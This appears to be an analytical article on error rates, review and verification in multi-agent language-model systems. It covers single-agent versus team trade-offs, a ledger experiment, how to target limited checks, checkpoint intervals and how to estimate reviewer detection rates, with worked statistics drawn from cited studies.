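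Kim and colleagues say that they gave every system the same total budget, which leaves each worker in a team with a smaller share. A team could then fail because its workers have too little budget to reason through the task, rather than because nobody checks their work. But the budgets may not have matched in practice. According to the appendix, a single agent could take up to ten steps, while the three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 between them. The published figures for success per token also imply that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens per task as a single agent. If so, small budgets are a less convincing explanation for the teams' failures, and a team that matches a single agent's success rate is less impressive.

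The finding that Kim and colleagues consider most robust is that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This finding doesn't involve error amplification. The rule was right for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the tests on software bugs and command-line tasks. But those tests had only 20 tasks each, so a success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. A single agent that scores well by luck will tend to look better than a team, and an unlucky one will tend to look worse, so chance alone produces the same pattern as the rule.

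The fitted equation also did poorly at choosing an architecture for newer models. Kim and colleagues report that it chooses the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. For web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it chose a hybrid team for all three models, and another type of team did better in each case. With the two Gemini models, even independent teams did slightly better than a single agent.

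### When the check itself fails

In *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records of failed runs instead of comparing scores. They classified the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and failed verification. Annotators agreed closely about which type applied, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues build on this classification.

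Failed verification includes runs in which nobody checks the result, runs with an incomplete or mistaken check, and runs that stop before the work is finished. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a team of agents wrote a chess program. The agent assigned to verify it checked only that the code compiled, not that the program followed the rules of chess, so this reviewer's detection rate for illegal moves was zero.

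The same could be true of any team that Kim and colleagues call centralized, because they use the term whenever an orchestrator looks at the workers' outputs, regardless of what share of the errors it catches. Counting the types of failure doesn't provide that share either, because calculating it also requires knowing how many errors the checks caught.

### One agent or many?

Theorists disagree about whether dividing a task should help. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela start from the data processing inequality, which implies that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that sees everything and makes full use of it should therefore do at least as well as a team that passes summaries around and uses the same number of tokens. Ao and colleagues similarly prove that, for ideal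 decision makers, delegation can't help unless the workers bring in new outside information. But Tang and colleagues prove that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as the task gets longer.

Anchan and Sen argue that the two sides make different assumptions. In Tang and colleagues' model, several agents attempt every step and a selector picks a right answer if there is one, while the single agent gets only one attempt. For 20 steps with a 5% chance of error at each, one agent gets everything right 35.8% of the time. With three independent attempts per step and a perfect selector, this rises to 99.8%. The gain comes from allowing extra attempts without counting the work they take, and it would be just as large if one agent made all of them.

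Models often get less accurate as the amount of text in their context grows, which gives a fresh worker with a short context an advantage. The sceptics assume this doesn't happen. Tran and Kiela themselves found that when they corrupted the text heavily enough, teams overtook a single agent. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes the same pattern and adds that teams helped weaker models more.

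Jwalapuram and colleagues found both outcomes in an audit that Anchan and Sen discuss. On reasoning questions, sampling one model several times and taking a vote beat six automated multi-agent frameworks, often at less than a tenth of the cost. On another task, which hid investors' transactions in long tables of prices, a division of labour that experts designed by hand raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost about 16% more. The automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points on the same task. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the experts' design, probably because it was too unreliable even with a short context.

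Anchan and Sen use this to derive a formula for how long a task must be before dividing it helps. Suppose L steps must all succeed. Their chances of success multiply, so the logarithms add, and each step's risk can be measured as a loss, −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance that the step fails. For small risks, the loss is almost equal to ε. In the simplest version of the model, every token in the context adds λ to a step's loss, and every step adds k tokens to the context. A single agent keeps all these tokens in its context. In a team, a new agent takes over after each step and reads a summary of s tokens, and the information missing from the summary adds a loss of h.

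At step t, the single agent has k(t − 1) − s more tokens to deal with than a fresh one would. Adding up the extra loss from step 2 to step L gives λ(L − 1)(kL/2 − s), while the team's handoffs cost (L − 1)h. The team is better off if the first amount is larger, which means

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

In Anchan and Sen's illustration, each step adds 400 tokens (k), a summary has 300, each token adds 0.000005 to the loss (λ) and each handoff adds 0.02 (h). One agent is better for up to 21 steps, and a team that hands off after every step is better from 22. If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, λ is zero and the team is never better. If handing off after every step is wasteful, each agent can do several steps. The best number of steps per agent for a long task is roughly √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five here.

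In the 20-part report, the parts don't build on each other, so handoffs should lose little. If keeping track of all the companies raised a single worker's error rate from 5% to 8% per part, its report would fail 81% of the time, compared with 64% for twenty fresh workers with the 5% rate.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen tested their model with the small language model gpt-oss-20b on a bookkeeping task. The language model had to update a bank balance after each transaction in a ledger. Some transactions reversed or released an earlier one and identified it only by its number, so the language model had to find the amount in its context or in a note. Administrative text padded each transaction to about 400 tokens.

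The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one growing conversation. In the team, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote the next agent a note listing the current balance, any money on hold and the last twelve transactions. Both systems processed the same 100 ledgers at each length.

The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and 71% when it held more than 36,000. Part of the increase came from percentage fees, which the grading marked wrong whenever the balance was already wrong, even if the model calculated the fee correctly. Without the fees, the error rate still rose from 2.1% to 68%.

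To measure how the notes affected errors, Anchan and Sen ran the same five transactions twice on another set of ledgers, once with the full history and once from a note. The model made fewer errors with a note of about the usual length, 2.0% compared with 5.2%, because its context was much shorter. After adjusting for context length, they estimated that a handoff added a loss of 0.036, equivalent to about a 3.5% chance of failure. The interval around this estimate is wide and includes zero.

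From these measurements they calculated how often each system should process a whole ledger correctly, leaving out the fees:

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Team, predicted | Team, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team also got the final balance right more often than the single agent, with success rates of 64% against 49% for the shortest ledgers and 10% against 0% for the longest. Assuming a fixed error rate would have been badly misleading for the single agent. At its initial error rate of 2.1%, the all-parts formula gives success rates of about 68%, 38% and 15%, from the shortest ledgers to the longest.

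The experiment supports the idea that dividing the work can lower p, but it tested only one language model, on one task, at a low reasoning setting. According to the mathematical model, a single agent should do better on ledgers of fewer than about ten transactions, but Anchan and Sen didn't run any that short. They settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. The single agent hit its token limit on 5.1% of steps and the team almost never did, but the team still did better on ledgers where neither hit the limit. Because of its notes, the team generated more text than the single agent on the shorter ledgers. On the longest ones, it generated about the same amount and read only a tenth as much.

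Better notes might have helped the team further. MAKER, the system that solved the million-step puzzle, passes on the complete position of the disks, so its handoffs lose almost no information. If even one handoff in 100,000 lost information the next step needed, the system would have almost no chance of completing a million steps correctly.

A long context doesn't always raise the error rate. In an earlier pilot, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems preceded by irrelevant text. It got 5.5% of the answers wrong with no added text and 6.0% with about 63,000 tokens of it. But in 51 responses (25.5%) with the longest text, it left out the answer line required by an instruction at the top of the prompt. The number was right in 47 of those responses, but a program that merges workers' outputs by looking for that line would have lost all 51. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating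 the instruction next to the question would prevent many of these failures without dividing the work.

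## Where should limited review go, and how can its effect be measured?

A reviewer may not have time to check every part. Suppose the reviewer who catches 80% of errors tosses a coin for each of the 20 parts and checks it only on heads. Assuming perfect repairs and no false alarms, a part is still wrong after this half-review with probability 5% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 3%, and

P(failure) = 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup> = 45.6%

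The chance that the report contains an error is 64.2% with no review, 45.9% when exactly ten of the twenty parts are checked, and 18.2% with full review, so half the checks bring about 40% of the benefit. Each check multiplies the chance that the whole report is right by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so a check adds more when the other parts are more likely to be right. The first check adds 1.5 percentage points to the report's chance of being right, and the twentieth adds 3.3.

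A program that produces many reports therefore does better by checking half of them completely, which leaves 41.2% of all reports wrong, than by checking ten parts of each. Both policies leave an average of 0.6 wrong parts per report, so the choice matters only if a single error ruins a report.

### Which parts deserve a check?

Some parts are riskier than others. Checking part i removes an error with probability p<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>. If an error there does harm h<sub>i</sub> and the check costs c<sub>i</sub>, the expected harm prevented per unit of cost is

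p<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>/c<sub>i</sub>

A fixed budget prevents the most harm if the program checks parts in descending order of this ratio, apart from a possible misfit at the end when the next check costs more than the money left. With made-up figures:

| Part | Error rate | Detection rate | Harm | Cost | Harm prevented per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company the client may buy | 2% | 90% | 10 | 2 | 0.09 |
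| Ordinary company | 5% | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Company with accounts the reviewer can't follow | 20% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Company whose records take days to obtain | 20% | 80% | 1 | 8 | 0.02 |

The two parts most likely to be wrong rank last for review, because the reviewer would miss most errors in one and checking the other would use too much of the limited review available. If false alarms can lead to damage, the program should subtract (1 − p)fb from the benefit, as in the earlier condition for when review does harm, and skip any part for which the result is negative.

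In an all-parts task every error does the same harm, so the choice of which parts to review depends only on each part's error rate, its detection rate and the effort of checking it. In the earlier report, 19 workers are wrong 3% of the time and one, assigned a much harder company, is wrong 43% of the time. Without review, the report fails 68.0% of the time. Checking only the hard part lowers this to 48.8%, and checking only the other 19 parts lowers it to 49.2%.

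In practice nobody knows each part's error rate, so the program needs an easily computed score that ranks parts by risk. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a weak verifier that uses few resources scores every step, and the score determines whether to call one that uses more. Suppose the score picks four parts of each report and these contain 60% of the errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of those removes 48% of all errors, the same share as if they had checked 12 parts at random.

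The unchecked parts then have an error rate of 5% × 0.4/0.8 = 2.5%, by the formula for unflagged outputs in *Auditing the Judge*. *Auditing the Judge* also notes that the share of errors selected and the error rate among the unchecked parts come from the same count, so good results on both count as one piece of evidence. Catching an extra tenth of the errors lowers the error rate among unchecked parts more where errors are common, so a comparison between two scores should use the same set of parts.

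Agreement between repeated attempts is one possible score. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) had GPT-5.1 answer each database question five times. Under their rule, an answer appears without a warning only if at least four of the five attempts give the same result and no automatic check finds a problem. On the Spider benchmark, 95.7% of the answers without a warning were right, compared with 92.6% of all answers. A language model graded the answers, and people have checked only a few of its grades.

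Venkat and Anjali also give an example in which five attempts could easily agree on a wrong answer. A sensible query for the number of sites in a state that hold a certain chemical returns 2, but the true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago.

### Close votes or unanimous votes?

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, work out when it is a mistake to choose the close results for checking if a program takes votes and can check only some of them.

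In their model, nine workers vote on a yes/no question. Ordinarily, each worker is independently wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, flawed evidence reaches all of them, and each is wrong 80% of the time. Without checks, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases, and about 85% of those errors occur when the evidence is flawed. A check replaces the majority's answer with the reviewer's, which is wrong 2% of the time whether or not the evidence is flawed.

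The program checks every vote that splits 5–4 or 6–3, about 26% of cases. This lowers the error rate to 7.93%, while the same number of random checks lowers it only to 9.06%. But if flawed evidence makes each worker wrong 90% of the time instead of 80%, checking close votes gives 9.98% and random checks do better, at 9.41%. (Close votes are slightly rarer in this case, so both rules check 24% of cases.)

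The model's formulas show how often the majority is wrong for each split:

| Vote | Majority wrong if workers err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Majority wrong if they err 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

When workers err 80% of the time in a shared failure, flawed evidence produces any given number of wrong votes exactly as often as sound evidence produces that number of right votes, so the size of the majority doesn't show whether the evidence was flawed. Close votes are still worth checking because they contain most of the ordinary mistakes. At 90%, flawed evidence makes all nine workers wrong 39% of the time, while sound evidence makes all nine right only 13% of the time, so a unanimous vote is a warning sign. The best policy is then to check all the unanimous votes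 first, then the 5–4 votes, then a few of the 8–1 votes, which lowers the error rate to 6.73%. With this number of checks, checking close votes works as well as checking votes at random when workers err about 86% of the time in a shared failure.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated these results by enumerating all 512 possible patterns of nine synthetic votes, without using a language model. The advice also depends on the ordinary error rate, because unanimity is suspicious only if workers agree more reliably on bad evidence than on good evidence. If workers were wrong 5% of the time under ordinary conditions and 90% of the time in shared failures, 55% of 5–4 majorities would be wrong but only 6% of unanimous ones, so close votes would again be the ones to review first.

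In the 80% case, if the reviewer relies on the same flawed evidence as the workers and is always wrong during shared failures, checking every vote gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none. Checking only the 5–4 votes still helps and gives 10.39%. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest labelling a sample of cases at each vote split to measure how often the majority and the reviewer are wrong, and recording which sources each worker used.

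### How often should a chain of steps be checked?

When each step builds on the one before, an undetected error spoils all the work after it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the original error usually occurred early, so a check at the end would have come after most of the work was wasted.

Zhao and colleagues analyse a program that checks the work every k steps and, if it finds an error, goes back to the last accepted point. With n steps, an error rate of p per step and a perfect check that costs c worker calls, the expected cost is the same as for checking groups of parts:

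(n/k)(k + c)(1 − p)<sup>−k</sup>

For a chain of 100 steps with p = 5%, this gives:

| Check after every | Cost in worker calls, c = 1 | Cost in worker calls, c = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 211 | 1,789 |
| 4 steps | 153 | 614 |
| 10 steps | 184 | 434 |
| 20 steps | 293 | 502 |
| 100 steps | 17,059 | 19,593 |

Checking too often wastes checks, but checking only at the end is far worse, because all 100 steps come out right less than 1% of the time and the program has to start from the beginning after each failure. The cheapest interval is

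k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − p)

which is about 4 steps for c = 1 and 11 for c = 16.

Computer engineers use a similar rule to decide how often a long computation should save its state in case it crashes. A crash is obvious immediately, so the computation loses only the work since the last save, which averages half an interval, and the best interval is about √(2c/p). A model's error stays hidden until the next check, so the whole interval's work is lost. This shortens the best interval to about √(c/p), so checks for hidden errors need to be about 1.4 times as frequent as saves for crashes.

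Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on their 16-step arithmetic chains. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 calls and predicted that checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would use the fewest calls among the intervals they tried. The measurements agreed in all three cases, so when a check counted as 16 calls, a single check at the end was best. The formula assumes that every step is equally risky. If the risk varies, the number of calls stays between the formula's values for the lowest and highest risk, provided those limits hold at every step regardless of what happened before. Knowing only the average error rate is not enough to guarantee that range.

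Perfect checks are rare and often take a lot of compute, so it can help to combine them with imperfect checks that take less. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a chain has 1,020 steps with a 5% error rate. An imperfect check of one step uses 0.2 calls, catches 99% of errors and rejects 5% of correct steps. A perfect check of a whole stretch of steps uses two calls.

| Policy | Cost in worker calls | Chains that end up wrong |
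|---|---|---|
| Perfect check every 5 steps | 1,845 | 0% |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1,666 | 0.6% |
| One cheap check on every step, perfect check every 51 steps | 1,435 | 0% |

The lightweight check removes most errors soon after they happen, so the program rarely has to go back far. The advantage shrinks with a weaker reviewer. If the lightweight check catches only 80% of errors, the combination takes about 1,725 calls and needs a perfect check every 10 to 12 steps.

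Checks may also draw on the same budget as the workers. Anchan and Sen show that a check is worthwhile only if a worker with a reduced budget, plus the check and a retry, fails no more often than an unchecked worker with the full budget. Suppose the check uses enough of the budget to raise a worker's error rate from 5% to 10%. If every caught error is repaired perfectly, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors lowers the rate to 2%, but one who catches 40% lowers it only to 6%, which is worse than the 5% without a check.

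### Estimating the rates from labelled parts

All these decisions need estimates of p, d and f. The basic method is to have someone with reliable sources label a random sample of parts as right or wrong. Iyengar uses a similar labelled pilot to plan retries. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If five of 100 parts are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. If errors are independent, that range implies that between 28% and 91% of unchecked 20-part reports would fail.

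The detection rate is harder to estimate because only wrong parts provide information about it. At a 5% error rate, someone has to label about 400 parts to find 20 wrong ones. If the reviewer flagged 16 of those 20, the interval for the detection rate is 56% to 94%, and the failure rate of the reviewed report could be from 6% to 36%.

Labelling only the parts that the reviewer flagged saves work, but it measures the reviewer's precision and not d, because the missed errors are all among the accepted parts. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had this problem. It compared nine sets of decisions by people and language models that screened studies for a literature review. Of the 316 studies known to belong in the review, seven appeared in only one of the nine sets. A study could be confirmed as relevant only if at least one of the original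 screening methods had let it through, so nobody knows how many relevant studies all of them missed.

An audit of accepted work fills this gap. Suppose a reviewer flags 135 of 1,000 parts, and a person finds that 40 of them are really wrong. The person also checks a random 200 of the 865 accepted parts and finds two errors, which suggests about nine among all 865. The estimate for d is then 40/49, or 82%. Since two errors in 200 is compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and 3.6%, d could be anywhere from 56% to 97%. The false alarm rate, about 10%, is known much more precisely because most parts are right.

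Once d and f are known, the share of parts that the reviewer flags in a new batch, s, gives an estimate of the workers' error rate without more labels:

p = (s − f)/(d − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the equivalent formula for accuracy, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If d = 80% and f = 10%, a flag rate of 13.5% implies p = 5%. If f is really 12%, the same flag rate implies p = 2.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the reviewer flags wrong parts only slightly more often than right ones.

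In one case in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the measured difference between two conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, while the difference based on a separate rater's labels was 7.0 points. The paper concludes that 48 labelled answers per condition were too few for a precise result.

An experiment can measure the effect of review without estimating d, f or the repair rates. The program sends a random half of the parts to review, and someone who doesn't know which half was reviewed labels the final versions of all of them. The difference in error rates includes failed repairs and correct parts that review broke. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, detecting a fall from 5% to 1% takes about 280 parts in each half. The choice must be random because, if the program sends its riskiest parts to review, those parts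 may still have more errors afterwards than the rest, even if review helped a great deal. A program that targets its checks should therefore reserve some for parts picked at random.

### Are planted errors a fair test?

Planting errors in correct work avoids the shortage of wrong parts, since the tester can make as many as needed. The tester also knows where the errors are. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

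*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared how often reviewers miss real and planted bugs in hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Twelve models each reviewed 42 designs in three versions: a correct one, one with a real bug made by a language model, and one with a small planted change. In total, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Someone who relied on the planted bugs would expect 1.8% of 20-part reports to fail after review, instead of the 5.4% implied by the miss rate for real bugs. Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out because it alters one visible detail, while a model's own bug is in code generated to look right.

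Planting errors also adds no information about false alarms, which occur when a reviewer rejects correct work. In Mahmud's main test, 11 of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of bugs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones, which gives some support for using carefully planted errors. But a planted error can look natural and still be easier to catch, so this doesn't show that reviewers would detect both kinds equally often. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the checking model accepted naturally wrong answers and deliberately corrupted ones at different rates.

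Real errors need careful labels as well. Mahmud found six designs with sound logic that failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before he removed them, they made up half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. A reviewer can also flag a faulty part for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but identified the actual bug in only 41%. The other flags would lead a worker to fix the wrong thing, so a test of detection should record the reason for each flag.

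### Counting errors that occur together

To measure dependence, the tester needs results for both workers, or both reviewers, on the same items. If A and B have error rates p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, and both are wrong on a share p<sub>AB</sub> of the items, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = (p<sub>AB</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub>)/√(p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>))

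Measuring the correlation between good workers' errors takes a lot of data because they are rarely wrong on the same question. Two workers with 5% error rates would both be wrong on an average of 2.5 of 1,000 questions if their errors were independent, 4.9 if the correlation were 0.05, and 16.8 if it were 0.3. A thousand questions are therefore enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 but not one of 0.05.

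*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes such an audit for doctors who work with a language model. In its example, the doctors are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71%. Even then, the pair would pass the proposed test for low overlap in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

Raw agreement is a poor substitute for this calculation. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared AI systems that looked for errors planted in scientific papers. Two systems that detect 80% and 91% of errors will agree on about 75% of them even if their detections are independent. The average correlation between the systems was 0.39. With that correlation, two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would both miss 10.2% of them, instead of the 4% expected with independent detections, and 9.8% of 20-part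 reports would fail instead of 3.9%.

### How many parts without an error are enough?

Suppose an audit finds no errors at all after review. The error rate could still be above zero, because a low rate often produces a clean sample. If the true rate is u, the chance of finding no errors in m independent parts is (1 − u)<sup>m</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the audit can't rule out with 95% confidence:

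u = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/m</sup> ≈ 3/m

By the *rule of three*, the error rate could still be about 3% after 100 parts without an error, and 46% of 20-part reports could fail. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) refers to a classic 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand of how to estimate an error rate when no errors have been found.

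If errors are independent, the error rate per part has to be at most 0.256% for the 20-part report to fail at most 5% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,170 reviewed parts in a row with no remaining errors (3/0.00256). An audit planned to allow one error would need about 1,850 parts.

Many good systems would fail such an audit. If the true error rate after review were 0.1%, only 2% of reports would be wrong, but the chance that 1,170 parts contained no errors would be just 31%. An auditor who catches only 80% of errors would need about 1,460 parts with no detected errors for the same assurance, and would have to know that their detection rate is 80%.

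Related parts provide less information than the same number of independent parts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 independent items without an error, and warns against treating pages from one bank statement as independent. For the 20-part report, counting whole reports instead of parts avoids some of this problem. Fifty-nine reports in a row without an error (1,180 parts) show that fewer than 5% of reports fail, no matter how the errors within a report depend on each other. This count also covers merging mistakes, as long as the auditor checks the finished reports. The reports must still be independent of one another, so 59 surveys of the same 20 companies wouldn't be enough.

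### When the model changes

Each rate is specific to a worker, a reviewer and a kind of task. A better worker makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them may pass the same tests, as Iyengar's figures for programming showed. The correlation can also rise, because the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* allows labels from one worker model to correct results for another only if the reviewer's rates are assumed to be the same for both.

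A newer or larger reviewer isn't always better. In Mahmud's test, GPT-5.4 rejected 29% of the correct designs, while the smaller open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 15%. Changing the prompt can also change these rates. The original prompt asked for a verdict followed by a reason. When Mahmud asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs.

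The system's owner can test a new reviewer or review prompt on the parts that people have already labelled. When a worker changes, however, someone has to label a new sample, because the old parts no longer show which mistakes the system makes.
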